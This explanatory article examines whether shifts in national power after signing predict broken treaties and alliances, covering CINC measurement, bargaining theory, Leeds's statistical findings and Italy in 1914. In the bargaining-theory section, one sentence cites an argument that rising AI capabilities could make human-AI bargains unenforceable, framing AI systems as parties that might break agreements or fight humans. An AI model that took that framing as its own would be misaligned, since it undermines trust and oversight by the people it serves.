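# Power shifts after signing as a predictor of treaty abrogation

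## Treaties, power shifts and how researchers measure them

States usually keep their treaty promises, and the ones they break tend to have been made under conditions that have since changed. The best statistical evidence comes from military alliances, because a war shows fairly clearly which allies kept their promises. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), the political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds studied alliance commitments from 1816 to 1944 and found that states fulfilled about 75 percent of them. She also found that a change in a member's power or in how it made policy strongly predicted failure.

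Later counts are lower. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, put the share of fulfilled alliances at about two-thirds over two centuries, and Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, put compliance at half. All of these figures leave out alliances that were never tested by war. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, objects that this skews the sample by excluding alliances that successfully deter attacks. It is therefore fair, though imprecise, to say that alliances are "usually" fulfilled.

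### Treaties, alliances and the missing enforcer

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the main rules on how states make and end treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, whatever the document is called, so a "pact", a "protocol" or an exchange of diplomatic notes can qualify. The preamble describes the rule *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept") as universally recognized. Article 26, quoted here from Trans-Lex's online edition, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* (1969), states the rule that a treaty in force is "binding upon the parties to it" and that they must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a state cannot use its own domestic law as an excuse for failing to perform a treaty.

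No world government enforces treaties. International courts hear some treaty disputes, but generally only when the states involved have consented, and no police force carries out the judgments. Political scientists call this lack of a common authority "anarchy", without implying disorder. States keep their commitments mostly because of what they could lose by breaking them. Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, note that breaking a formal commitment gives audiences at home and abroad reason to doubt a leader's credibility and competence. The partner may also stop cooperating on other matters, such as trade.

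Leeds and Savun define an alliance as a formal agreement among independent states to cooperate militarily. *Alliance treaties* (Poast and Dancy, 2026) uses a written agreement to distinguish formal alliances from states that merely happen to be on the same side. It sorts the promises into clauses on defence, offence, consultation, neutrality and non-aggression, which differ greatly in what they require. For example, a state that has promised only to consult its partner in a crisis does not break that promise by staying out of the war.

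Many alliance treaties limit allies' obligations to a particular enemy or region, and many never require anyone to fight. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, when Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) judged allies against the exact terms they had signed, they found alliances reliable 74.5 percent of the time, far more often than earlier work had suggested.

### How a treaty ends

Most of the ways a treaty can end involve no broken promise, although people often call any treaty that has stopped operating "broken".

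| Ending | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled expiry | The treaty reaches the end of its term and lapses | Germany declined to renew its three-year Reinsurance Treaty with Russia in 1890 |
| Violation | A party fails to do what the treaty requires, whether or not it renounces the treaty | Germany annexed its treaty partner Austria in 1938 |
| Abrogation | One party ends the treaty early, with no right under the treaty to do so | The new Soviet government renounced all of Russia's alliances in 1917 |
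| Withdrawal | A party leaves by a procedure that the treaty or general law allows | The United Kingdom left the European Union in 2020 under Article 50 of the EU treaty |
| Renegotiation | The parties agree to replace the main obligations | The United States and Japan replaced their 1951 security treaty with a new one in 1960 |
| Loss of independence | A party can no longer conduct its own foreign policy | The German invasion of 1939 ended Poland's alliance with Britain |

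The Vienna Convention lists the lawful ways to exit a treaty. A state may leave under the treaty's own terms or with the consent of the other parties (Article 54), and the parties may replace a treaty with a later one (Article 59). A breach by one party can give the others grounds to end or suspend the treaty (Article 60). A fundamental change of circumstances can also be a ground for exit, but only within narrow limits (Article 62).

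Statistical studies use coarser categories than lawyers do. Leeds and Savun classified 304 bilateral alliances formed between 1816 and 1989, counting some more than once because a major amendment starts a new entry. Of these, 105 ended in violation, 75 in renegotiation, 47 at their scheduled end and 33 when a member lost its independence. Another 27 were still in force at the end of 2001, and successor treaties had carried on the main obligations of the remaining 17. The "violation" category includes abrogation, and lawful withdrawal has no category of its own. Leeds and Savun group violation and renegotiation together as premature termination, which covers 180 alliances, or 59 percent.

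The category of scheduled expiry also combines alliances that had served their purpose with alliances that a member no longer valued and allowed to run out. A state whose power has changed since signing may find it easier to wait two years for a treaty to expire than to break it, and the treaty then appears in the data as fulfilled.

Deciding when an alliance ended takes judgment. Leeds and Savun look first at what the governments themselves said. Kenya took no active part in the war between Somalia and Ethiopia in 1977–78, but Kenya and Ethiopia reaffirmed their defence pact afterwards, so they count the alliance as continuing. Where the governments left no statement, they look for a fixed expiry date, a clear violation, a break in diplomatic relations or a new treaty that absorbs or contradicts the old one. A revolution does not end an alliance by itself. Russia's alliances ended in 1917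 because the new Soviet government said they had, whereas the Russian government of 1991 promised to honour the Soviet Union's agreements.

### Measuring power: the CINC score

To test whether power shifts predict broken treaties, researchers need a number for power. The usual choice is the CINC score, short for Composite Indicator of National Capability. It comes from the Correlates of War Project, a long-running academic effort to collect data on war. The current release, the Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers 1816 to 2022. The score is a state's share of the world's material capabilities in a given year, and it has six components:

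- military expenditure
- military personnel
- energy consumption
- iron and steel production
- urban population
- total population

The calculation has three steps. For each component, the project adds up the amounts for all states in that year. It divides each state's amount by the world total to get a share, and then it averages the state's shares, giving each component equal weight:

CINC = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6

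Here each s is the state's share of the world total for one component. The Correlates of War Project's codebook, *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017), gives the example of a state with shares of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.076, which average to a score of 0.031, or 3.1 percent of world capabilities. A state would score 1 only if it held the entire world total for every component. The United States in 1945 has the highest score on record, according to *cow_nmc*, a help page for the statistics package peacesciencer.

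Leeds and Savun measure change by dividing each member's score in the current year by its score when the alliance was formed. If either member's score has risen or fallen by more than 10 percent, they code the alliance as having had a power shift. Earlier researchers looked for changes within five-year windows, which reveals little about how far a state has moved from its position at signing.

Suppose a state's share of world capabilities rises from 5.0 percent to 5.6 percent. The increase is only 0.6 percentage points, but it is 12 percent of the state's starting share (5.6 / 5.0 = 1.12), so the state passes the threshold. A tiny state whose share rises from 0.050 to 0.056 percent also passes.

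Now suppose that its partner grew equally fast, from 2.0 to 2.24 percent. The first state is still 2.5 times as strong as the second, as it was at signing, but the alliance counts as having had a power shift because the measure compares each state with the whole world, not with its partner. The measure can also miss a shift between the partners. If two states start at 5.0 percent each and one rises to 5.45 while the other falls to 4.55, the first is now about 20 percent stronger than the second. The alliance doesn't count as having had a power shift, because neither state's world share has changed by more than 10 percent.

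Leeds and Savun measure a member's power against the rest of the world because allies want protection from outsiders, and that standing affects how useful the member is as an ally. This seems right for an alliance against a third country. But it is a poor guide to whether one party has grown stronger relative to the other, and readers can easily mistake a finding about the first kind of shift for one about the second. The 10 percent threshold is a smaller concern. Leeds and Savun call it arbitrary, but they reached the same conclusion about power and premature termination with thresholds from 5 to 30 percent.

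The score has weaknesses, and the Correlates of War Project acknowledges several of them. The project defines power as the ability to exercise and resist influence, and warns that material capabilities are not the same thing. The score omits geography, the effectiveness of political institutions, and the competence of a country's citizens and security officials. Its personnel figure is a head count, so a new conscript counts as much as a veteran pilot. It reflects technology only indirectly, through spending and industrial output, and has no separate component for nuclear weapons. Researchers studying weapons technology have to use a separate dataset, the project's *Arms Technology Data (v1.0)*, which tracks 29 arms technologies.

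A share can also move when the state itself has not. If a large rival collapses, everyone else's share goes up.

The data are also incomplete and sometimes wrong. About 83 percent of the yearly entries have figures for all six components, and for the rest the Correlates of War Project averages the components it has. From 2002 the urban population series uses a different definition of a city, which may produce a false jump between 2001 and 2002. One typing error put Russia's armed forces in 2000 at 15.2 million people instead of about 1 million, which raised Russia's score from 0.05 to 0.11 until the project corrected it. Errors that large are presumably rare, but a much smaller error could push a measured change past a 10 percent threshold.

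### Measuring institutions and treaty terms

Domestic institutions can also change after signing. To measure this, Leeds and Savun use the Polity dataset, which rates each country every year on two 11-point scales, one for democracy and one for autocracy. They mark an alliance as changed if either member has moved at least two points on these scales since the alliance was formed. A coup that lowers a country's democracy score from 8 to 5 would count, but an ordinary election that brings in a new party normally would not, even if the new government dislikes the alliance. The results held when they required a change of one point or three. Under their rules, a country in the middle of a political transition has no usable score, even though its foreign policy may be least settled then.

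Information on the alliances themselves comes from the Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions (ATOP) dataset. *Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions, 1815-1944* (Leeds, Ritter and colleagues, 2002) introduced the dataset, which now covers agreements signed up to 2018, according to the data catalogue of the Quality of Government (QoG) Institute in Gothenburg. ATOP's coders read each treaty and record what the members promised, under what conditions and for how long, so researchers can check behaviour against the actual promise. But only 30 percent of the alliances in Leeds and Savun's sample name the state or states they are aimed at, so researchers have to estimate the threat from other data.

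### What the statistical models estimate

Two kinds of model do most of the work in this literature.

A logit model suits questions with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an ally broke its promise when war came. Researchers use it to estimate how much a given factor raises or lowers the odds of a "yes", holding the other measured factors constant. The odds are the probability of a "yes" divided by the probability of a "no", so doubling the odds does not double the probability. If states break a quarter of their commitments, the odds of a violation are 1 to 3. A factor that doubles those odds makes them 2 to 3, which raises the probability of a violation from 25 to 40 percent.

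A hazard model suits questions about how long agreements last. The hazard is the rate at which agreements still in force end at a given moment. The model can also use alliances still in force when the data end. Researchers call these alliances "censored" because they know only that each one lasted at least until then.

Leeds and Savun use the Cox model, which doesn't require assuming whether alliances become more or less fragile as they age. It compares alliances that have had a power shift with alliances of the same age that haven't. This helps because older alliances have had more time both to cross the 10 percent line and to break down.

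Hazard models express their results as ratios. Leeds and Savun report that a power shift, measured against the world, is associated with an 88 percent higher hazard of premature termination. This is a relative increase, not the share of such alliances that end early. If 5 in every 100 alliances would otherwise end prematurely in a given year, an 88 percent increase would raise that to about 9.4 in 100, or by 4.4 percentage points. The 5 is only an illustration, because the ratio alone does not show how common early endings are.

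Leeds and Savun separate violation from renegotiation by running a model for each and treating alliances that ended in any other way as censored. This "competing risks" approach assumes that, once the measured factors are accounted for, the risk of one ending is independent of the risk of another. That assumption is strong here because Leeds and Savun expect the two endings to be substitutes. A leader who could credibly walk out is well placed to get better terms instead.

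## Why a change in power can undo an agreement: bargaining theory

A power shift can undo an agreement even when both parties are honest, know each other's strength and would be worse off fighting. Political scientists explain this with a bargaining model in which two states divide something they both want, but either can choose to fight for all of it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, set out the standard version, and Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same logic applies to several kinds of conflict.

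### The range of acceptable terms

Because war harms both sides, two states would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of territory a war would produce. So for Fearon, a state's expectation of gain does not fully explain a war. An explanation must also identify what kept the two sides from a deal that both would have preferred.

In Fearon's illustration, two players can share $100 if they agree on a split. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

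The general version sets the value of the prize at 1. One party would win a conflict with probability p, and fighting costs each side c. That party can expect p − c from fighting, so it accepts any share above that. Its opponent can expect 1 − p − c, so it concedes any share below p + c. The acceptable terms run from p − c to p + c, a range 2c wide that exists only because fighting is costly.

Fearon measures the cost of war, c, relative to the value of the prize. If two states care little about what they would win, c is large even when a war would do little damage. A minor dispute therefore leaves a wide range of terms acceptable to both sides, and only a very large power shift would give either a reason to fight.

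The model assumes that the parties can divide the prize and that neither likes gambling for its own sake. Some prizes, such as a throne or a holy site, look impossible to divide. Powell argues that even then both sides would prefer a lottery to a war with the same odds, since a lottery destroys nothing. But the loser might fight anyway.

### When a shift breaks fixed terms

Suppose c is 0.1 and one party would win a conflict with probability 0.7. Both parties would then accept a treaty that gives it any share from 0.6 to 0.8. If its chance of winning later falls to 0.3, the acceptable range becomes 0.2 to 0.4. The two ranges don't overlap, so no fixed share is acceptable to both parties before and after the change.

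A treaty can survive a smaller fall in power. At p = 0.6 the range of acceptable shares is 0.5 to 0.7, so a treaty that gave the party 0.65 can stand. Fixed terms can last only if the shift is no larger than 2c, here 0.2. Even a shift within that limit can break a treaty whose terms were already near the edge of the range. A share of 0.75, for example, was acceptable at p = 0.7 but is too much at p = 0.6. The most durable share is the middle of the original range, which remains acceptable after a shift of up to c in either direction. If a government instead takes the largest share a weak neighbour will accept, any later fall in its relative power can break the treaty.

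In this model, one party gains power only as the other loses it, because p depends on how the two would fare against each other. After p falls from 0.7 to 0.3, the party that holds 0.65 would gladly keep the treaty. Its opponent has 0.35 under the treaty but could expect 0.6 by fighting, so only the opponent has a reason to break it.

War is still avoidable, because both sides would prefer any new share between 0.2 and 0.4 to fighting. The model is therefore as compatible with renegotiation as with violation. The alternative to agreement also need not be war. Powell's general version requires only that each party can use some form of power to secure a payoff, and the examples include coups and civil wars. For many treaties, the alternative is to have no treaty, and a party's payoff without the treaty replaces p − c.

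### Fighting before the shift

If the parties expect the shift, the declining side may act before it happens. A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later.

Suppose two sides bargain over a prize of 1 in each of two periods and value the later prize as much as the earlier one. The declining side would win a war with probability 0.7 in the first period and 0.3 in the second. Each side loses 0.1 in a war, whoever wins, and the winner of a first-period war takes both prizes. The rising side makes the offer in the second period.

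The declining side can expect 2(0.7) − 0.1 = 1.3 from fighting now. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the entire prize, 1, in the first period. In the second period, the rising side has to offer only what the declining side could then get by fighting, which is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Peace therefore gives the declining side at most 1.2, so it fights.

The rising side can expect only 2(0.3) − 0.1 = 0.5 from the war, and the two sides together end up with 1.8 out of a possible 2. If the rising side could bind itself to hand over 0.4 in the second period instead of 0.2, the declining side would get 1.4 and the rising side 0.6, so both would do better than at war. But once the second period arrives, the rising side has no reason to hand over the extra 0.2, and both sides know this in advance. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one side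 will later have reason to break it.

The outcome depends partly on who makes the later offer. If the declining side made it, it could demand 0.4, because the rising side would gain only 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 by fighting. Peace would then be worth 1.4 to the declining side, so it would not attack.

Powell's general condition identifies the cases in which bargaining must fail whoever makes the offers. It compares two quantities:

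- the growth, from one period to the next, in what the rising side can secure by force
- the surplus that peace preserves, which is everything there is to divide minus what each side could secure by force now

If the amount the rising side can secure by force grows by more than the surplus, no believable promise can keep the declining side from fighting. In the example, the surplus is 2 − 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.2. The rising side can secure 0.5 by force now and 0.6 later, a growth of only 0.1, so peace is still possible. If its later chance of victory were 0.9 instead of 0.7, it could secure 0.8 later, a growth of 0.3, and would then never leave the declining side more than 0.2. The declining side would get at most 1.2 from peace but 1.3 from fighting now, so it would fight, whoever makes the later offer.

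The speed of a rise in power matters as much as its size. A rise that takes thirty years may never exceed the surplus in any one period, while the same rise over two years might.

How large a shift it takes depends heavily on how one models the cost of war. In Fearon's version the periods go on forever and the rising side makes the demands. Its chance of victory goes from p₁ to p₂ after the first period and stays there. The declining side attacks if

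δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is the declining side's cost of war and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that states give to the next period compared with this one. With δ at 0.9 and c at 0.1, the right-hand side is only 0.001, and a rise from 0.30 to 0.34 is enough to cause a war.

That result looks far too sensitive to small shifts in power, since states often grow by a few points without anyone attacking them. Powell notes, about a related model of Fearon's, that a one-time loss is almost negligible compared with benefits that last forever. In Powell's own version, war permanently destroys a fraction d of the benefits, and the declining side makes the offers. Patient states then fight if the increase in the rising side's probability of victory, multiplied by 1 − d, exceeds d. The increase must exceed about 11 percentage points if war destroys a tenth of the benefits, and 25 if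 it destroys a fifth.

### Russia in 1914, Finland in 1939

In this model, a declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, not a later attack by its rival. Fearon applies this to 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia might never have attacked Germany or Austria-Hungary, but it could have pressed harder in the Balkans, which Austrian leaders thought would endanger their multinational empire. A Russian promise of restraint might have served everyone, but Fearon considers it so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

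In Fearon's account, this logic made German leaders more willing to risk the First World War but didn't produce the war on its own, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Historians and political scientists disagree about how much preventive motives matter in general. Fearon quotes A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but also cites Jack Levy's argument that preventive motives are rarely enough by themselves to cause a war.

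Sometimes the agreement itself causes the power shift. In 1939 Stalin asked Finland for some small islands that he apparently thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the stronger position the islands would give him to demand more, and the Winter War followed. Each side might have preferred a limited transfer to a war, but nothing could guarantee that Stalin would demand no more.

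However, Powell reports Fearon's result that if each small piece of territory changes the military balance only slightly, the holder can concede territory piece by piece and no war occurs. Bargaining breaks down when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, shifts the balance abruptly.

Fearon also describes a remedy, in which a rising state may avoid an attack by giving away or limiting some of the sources of its new strength. He interprets a practice in classical European diplomacy as an example of this, where states that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals "compensation" elsewhere.

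Agreements can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with a power shift. Leaders know things about their own forces and resolve that their rivals don't, and they have reason to bluff. Powell adds the expense of deterrence as another reason. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. The commitment problem matters here because it can undo an agreement even when no one bluffs or makes a mistake. Researchers have since tested it in laboratory experiments. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that fast-growing AI capabilities would create the same problem, making bargains between humans and AI systems hard to keep.

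### Why allies leave

Allies mostly pool their strength against someone else rather than divide a prize between themselves, so a power shift affects an alliance differently. Leeds and Savun argue that a member that grows weaker adds less to deterrence and joint defence. It can also safely promise less, because a war is now more likely to end in defeat. A member that grows stronger can rely more on its own forces and may come to value its freedom of action above its partner's help. Walt (1997), in *Why alliances endure or collapse*, likewise argues that alliances can fail when members acquire other means of protection.

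A change in either direction can therefore lower an alliance's value to one of its members. Membership requires joint planning and constant consultation, and it carries the risk of having to fight someone else's war. A leader has reason to leave once these burdens outweigh the benefits, even if the alliance is still useful.

An alliance needs two willing members, so it won't survive if the stronger one loses interest. This holds even though the weaker state has more reason to stay, because its partner is now a more useful ally and it needs that partner more than before.

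Miyaoka's *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model* summarizes a 1991 argument by the political scientist James Morrow that the effect of a power shift depends on the type of alliance. In some alliances both members mainly supply military strength. In others, which Morrow calls asymmetric, a major power supplies security and a minor power supplies "autonomy", for example by providing bases or letting the major power influence its policies. Morrow expects a change in either member's strength to upset the first type, because the members must divide the benefits again. In an asymmetric alliance, a change in the minor power's strength should rarely end the arrangement, because the minor power never contributed strength in the first place. Morrow also expects an ally that grows stronger to demand more autonomy.

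Miyaoka tests these ideas against Japan's alliance with the United States. Japan's military spending has risen since the 1960s, apart from the 2000s, and Japan has taken on a wider range of military tasks. Yet the area of the American bases barely changed between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s, and Japan's payments towards the American presence mostly rose. The alliance lasted, as Morrow would expect, but Japan didn't take back autonomy as it contributed more. This is weak evidence about power shifts because Miyaoka measures spending in yen, and that spending can rise while a country's strength relative to its ally, or to the world, stays level or falls.

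### Who breaks the agreement

Bargaining theory and the alliance-value argument both link power shifts to broken agreements, but they point to different culprits.

| What happens | Bargaining theory | Alliance-value argument |
|---|---|---|
| One party unexpectedly gains on the other | The party that gained demands better terms or breaks the treaty | The party that gained may leave because it needs less help |
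| One party unexpectedly grows weaker, and the other doesn't | The other party demands better terms or breaks the treaty | Either may leave: the other party gets less from the alliance, and the weaker one can no longer afford its promises |
| Both parties expect one of them to decline soon | The party about to decline may act first | Neither has reason to leave while the alliance is still worth its cost |
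| Both parties grow equally fast against the rest of the world | Neither has a new reason to break the treaty | Either may leave, because each needs the other less |

The two arguments differ most clearly in the last row. If two allies each double their share of world capabilities, the balance between them is unchanged, so Fearon's model gives no reason to expect trouble, while the alliance-value argument gives strong reason to expect it.

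Leeds and Savun's measure, a state's share of world power, therefore suits the alliance-value argument better than it suits bargaining theory. To test whether a rising state breaks its bargains with a rival that has fallen behind, researchers need to measure the state's power relative to its rival's and record which side ended the treaty.

### Shifts that the parties expect

Leeds and Savun assume that leaders sign alliances with reasonable expectations about future costs and benefits. If so, a change that everyone foresaw should do little damage, because the negotiators will have allowed for it, for example with a short term, a review date or a share that changes over time.

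In the earlier example, one party's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.3. If both sides expect the fall, and each conflict would be over one period's prize only, a treaty can give that party 0.7 of the prize in the first period and 0.3 in the second, which are both within the acceptable range for their period. A treaty that fixes the party's share at 0.7, signed by negotiators who expected no change, fails as soon as the fall occurs.

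Agreement is harder if the winner of a war today would take both prizes. A schedule of 0.7 and then 0.3 gives the declining side a total of 1.0, less than the 1.3 it can expect by fighting, so the treaty has to give it a larger share early. A schedule of 1 and then 0.35 gives the declining side 1.35 and leaves the rising side 0.65, more than the 0.5 it could expect from war. But the 0.35 is a promise, and when the time comes the rising side will be able to force the declining side down to 0.2.

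Foreseeing a power shift therefore protects an agreement only when the parties can trust each other to honor the later terms. If they foresee a shift too large for any credible terms, they may never sign, and the failed bargain won't appear in a dataset of treaties. Among the treaties that states do sign, unexpected shifts should therefore cause most of the harm.

The statistical studies can't easily separate expected shifts in power from unexpected ones. They count a 10 percent change since signing the same way whether or not the negotiators expected it. If leaders do plan ahead, the measured average effect combines fairly harmless shifts with damaging ones, and an unexpected shift is probably worse for an alliance than the average suggests.

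Some evidence suggests that leaders do plan ahead. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds argue in *Careful Commitments* that democratic leaders face serious consequences for violating past commitments, and that because they foresee this, they take care to sign agreements they expect to fulfil. They may therefore prefer limited or flexible promises, in which case a good record of compliance can partly reflect how modest those promises were.

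### What can hold a treaty together

The calculations so far leave out any penalty for breaking a promise. In the two-period example, the declining side needs slightly more than 0.3 in the second period to prefer peace, but the rising side would rather give it 0.2. A penalty a little above 0.1, in lost trade or lost trust, would be enough to make the promise believable and prevent the war.

Reputation is one possible source of that penalty. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* describes how an unreliable partner may fail to join a war, and how allying with one can leave a state more vulnerable than it was without an alliance. A government with a record of broken promises should therefore find it harder to attract allies. But the penalty has limits, because states do sometimes sign alliances with partners they know are unreliable.

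Repeated dealings also help, because a betrayed partner can withhold later cooperation. Fearon points out that this threat fails if one betrayal can eliminate the victim for good. It should therefore work better for a trade agreement than for a truce between enemies who could destroy each other.

Past investment is a third source of stability. Members cannot recover what they spent on negotiation and joint planning, whether or not the alliance continues, but that spending has often produced something useful, such as forces that can fight together. With a new partner, they would have to start from nothing. Leeds and Savun conclude that leaders may keep an alliance they would not sign today, because ending or replacing it would leave them worse off than keeping it. Strong leadership can have a similar effect, and Walt gives NATO as an example of an alliance that can survive such strains.

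Each of these supports depends to some degree on power. As one party outgrows the other, it has less to fear from the weaker party's retaliation and less to lose if their cooperation ends. The reactions of other states may not weaken as much. A rising state that can ignore its treaty partner may still want loans, markets and allies elsewhere, but it risks losing them only if outsiders notice the breach and care about it.

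## Decisions to honour or break alliances when war comes

In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, Leeds examined 143 decisions that states faced between 1816 and 1944, when a war had activated a promise to an ally. States honoured the alliance in 115 of them, or 80.4 percent. The best predictor of a broken promise was a change since signing in the deciding state's share of world power, measured by its CINC score. Leeds estimated that an otherwise average state had a 6 percent chance of breaking its promise if its score had changed by no more than 10 percent, and a 41 percent chance if it had changed by more.

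### When a promise comes due

Researchers find such decisions by starting with a list of wars and looking up the alliances of the states that fought. They then read each treaty to see whether the war activated its promises. Lawyers call the activating event the *casus foederis*. For example, the United States promised to defend its partners in the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO), a Cold War alliance, only against communist aggression. As FFI notes, SEATO therefore did not oblige the United States to help Pakistan, a fellow member, against India in 1971, although a separate 1959 agreement did.

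Leeds and colleagues treat a promise as honoured if the ally did what it promised, whether that was to fight beside its partner or to stay neutral. They also count a state as reliable if it promised only neutrality but fought on its partner's side. They treat the treaty as violated if the ally fought against its partner, or stayed out after promising to fight.

These rules explain much of the difference between their fulfilment rate of 74.5 percent and the earlier estimates. In 1980, Sabrosky found a rate of 27 percent, and Siverson and King found 23 percent. Both studies looked at whether allies joined the war, so a state that kept a promise to stay neutral could appear to have broken its commitment.

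Leeds's 80.4 percent is based on the decisions of individual states, while the 74.5 percent is based on whole alliances, so the two figures are consistent. If an enemy attacks one of three allies and only one of the other two helps, the alliance has failed even though one of the two decisions honoured it.

### Which changes mattered

Leeds argues that states rarely sign alliances they expect to break, since forming and maintaining them takes substantial effort and resources. That leaves two likely sources of violation. Some governments may sign without meaning to fight, particularly if a breach would do them little harm. Others sign in good faith but break the treaty after circumstances change.

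Her statistical model has five yes-or-no factors. Two concern what the deciding state would lose by breaking the treaty: whether it is a democracy and whether it is a major power. Two concern change since signing: whether the state's CINC score has moved by more than 10 percent and whether its Polity democracy score has moved by two points or more. The last is whether the ally in need was an original target in the war.

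Leeds found that a power shift raises the chance of violation from 6 percent to 41 percent, which increases the odds roughly elevenfold, from about 0.06 to about 0.69. A change in domestic institutions adds 24 percentage points to the chance of violation. Non-democracies and major powers were also more likely to break their promises, as she expected, because they suffer less for doing so.

Gains and losses of power both predicted treaty violation. This fits the alliance-value argument but is hard to reconcile with any theory in which only strong states break treaties.

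Change in the ratio of the two allies' capabilities did not predict violation. Leeds's finding therefore concerns a state's standing in the world and does not directly support the claim that a state breaks its agreements when it outgrows the other party.

The result on ratios isn't evidence against that claim, though, because with only 28 violations a model can easily miss a moderate effect. Allies are also an odd group to look at, since they have less to divide between themselves than rivals do. Peace treaties or arms control agreements, where each party fears the other, would be a much better test.

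Leeds found that the age of an alliance had no effect of its own on whether states honoured it once her model included change since signing. But age and change are highly correlated. To separate the two, researchers would need many old alliances between states whose power had barely changed, and many young alliances between states whose power had changed a lot. The result suggests that change matters more than the passage of time, but 143 decisions are too few to be sure.

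### How much 28 violations can show

The model correctly identifies 13 of the 28 violations (46 percent), which shows that a strong predictor can still leave most of the outcome unexplained. Because states usually honoured their alliances, a prediction that every ally would do so would have been correct 80.4 percent of the time.

A common rough rule in statistics is to have about ten events per explanatory factor. Leeds's model has five factors and 28 violations, fewer than six for each, so the exact figures of 6 and 41 percent are less reliable than the direction of the effect. The decisions are also not fully independent, because several can belong to the same war, and a government deciding whether to fight in a general European war watches what the others do.

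*A Winning Proposition?*, by Stephen Long (not Leeds's co-author Andrew Long), reanalysed the same cases. Long added a count of the wars the ally in need had won, on the theory that states prefer to join a likely winner. Allies with more past victories were less likely to be betrayed, but this result was fragile and disappeared when he subtracted past defeats from victories.

The result for power held up better. A change in the deciding state's capabilities still had the largest effect on the probability of violation, followed by a change in its institutions, then the partner's war record, then democracy. Major-power status no longer had a statistically significant effect. Long's main analysis also dropped 17 cases in which the ally had no earlier wars to count. The finding on power therefore holds with an additional control, but it remains untested on new cases because the analysis included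 none.

Long also cites work by the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who found that CINC scores and similar measures are only slightly better than a coin toss at predicting who wins a war. It is a little surprising, then, that changes in such a crude score predict broken promises so well. This may be because a state whose share of world power has moved by more than 10 percent has often changed in other ways too, such as by industrializing, losing a war, or acquiring new territory and new enemies. If so, the change in CINC score may be less a measure of military strength than a sign that the state's circumstances have changed since it signed.

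A dangerous neighbourhood could also cause both the power shift and the violation. The political scientists Nieman and Gibler find that allies are more likely to abandon their commitments in hostile surroundings, and that democracies are no more reliable than other states after accounting for this. They argue that democracies look more reliable because they are concentrated in regions that have become peaceful, where they rarely have to act on their commitments. They point to France, which abandoned Czechoslovakia in 1938 although both were democracies.

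Their argument is aimed at Leeds's finding on democracy, but it could also apply to power. States that feel threatened buy weapons and enlarge their armies, which tends to raise their CINC scores. Some of the apparent effect of power shifts may therefore be due to the threats that caused them. This seems unlikely to account for all of a 35-point difference, but none of Leeds's five factors measures how threatening a state's surroundings were.

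### Italy in 1914

With so few violations, each judgement about who broke a promise matters, and some are hard, such as the one about Italy's conduct in the First World War.

Italy joined Germany and Austria-Hungary in the Triple Alliance in 1882, and the three countries last renewed it in 1912. The treaty required Italy to fight if two or more outside great powers attacked one of its partners without direct provocation, and to help Germany against an unprovoked attack by France. In the summer of 1914 Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, and Germany declared war on Russia and then on France. Italy announced that it would stay neutral.

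The Italian government argued that its partners had started the war, so the treaty did not apply. It also complained that Austria-Hungary had acted in the Balkans without the prior agreement on compensation that the treaty required. Germany and Austria-Hungary replied that Russia had forced the war on them by backing Serbia and mobilizing its army. Italy's neutrality in 1914 therefore counts as a violation only if one accepts the German and Austrian account.

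Italy's next actions are also hard to code, though they are easier to condemn. In April 1915 it secretly agreed to join the other side in return for territory. In May it renounced the Triple Alliance, which had about five years left to run, and declared war on Austria-Hungary. Under the rule that an ally violates a treaty by fighting against its partner, this would count as a violation. A defender of Italy could answer that Austria-Hungary had broken the treaty first and so released Italy from it, or that no alliance existed by the time Italy went to war. The second argument isn't very persuasive, since it would let any state escape a charge of violation by renouncing its treaty a few weeks before attacking.

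Researchers must also choose the date from which to measure the change in power. Italy's share of world power had 32 years to change by 10 percent if they count from the start of the alliance in 1882, but less than two years if they count from its renewal in 1912. Depending on these choices, Italy's decision in 1914 could count as a violation after a power shift, a violation without one, or no violation.

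A measured power shift would also explain little about Italy's motives. Italian nationalists had wanted Trentino and Trieste, both under Austrian rule, since before the alliance existed. By 1915 Britain, France and Russia could offer Italy these lands at Austria-Hungary's expense, and Italy's partners were reluctant to match the offer. A model might well predict this violation correctly from a change in Italy's CINC score while the main cause was an old ambition and a better offer.

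### Attackers choose which alliances to test

A more general problem is that the alliances tested by war are not a random sample. Long summarizes Alastair Smith's 1995 argument that a state considering an attack weighs whether its target's ally will intervene. If the alliance looks solid, the state does not attack, and the alliance never enters the data. The alliances that do face a war are therefore disproportionately those that the attacker expected to fail.

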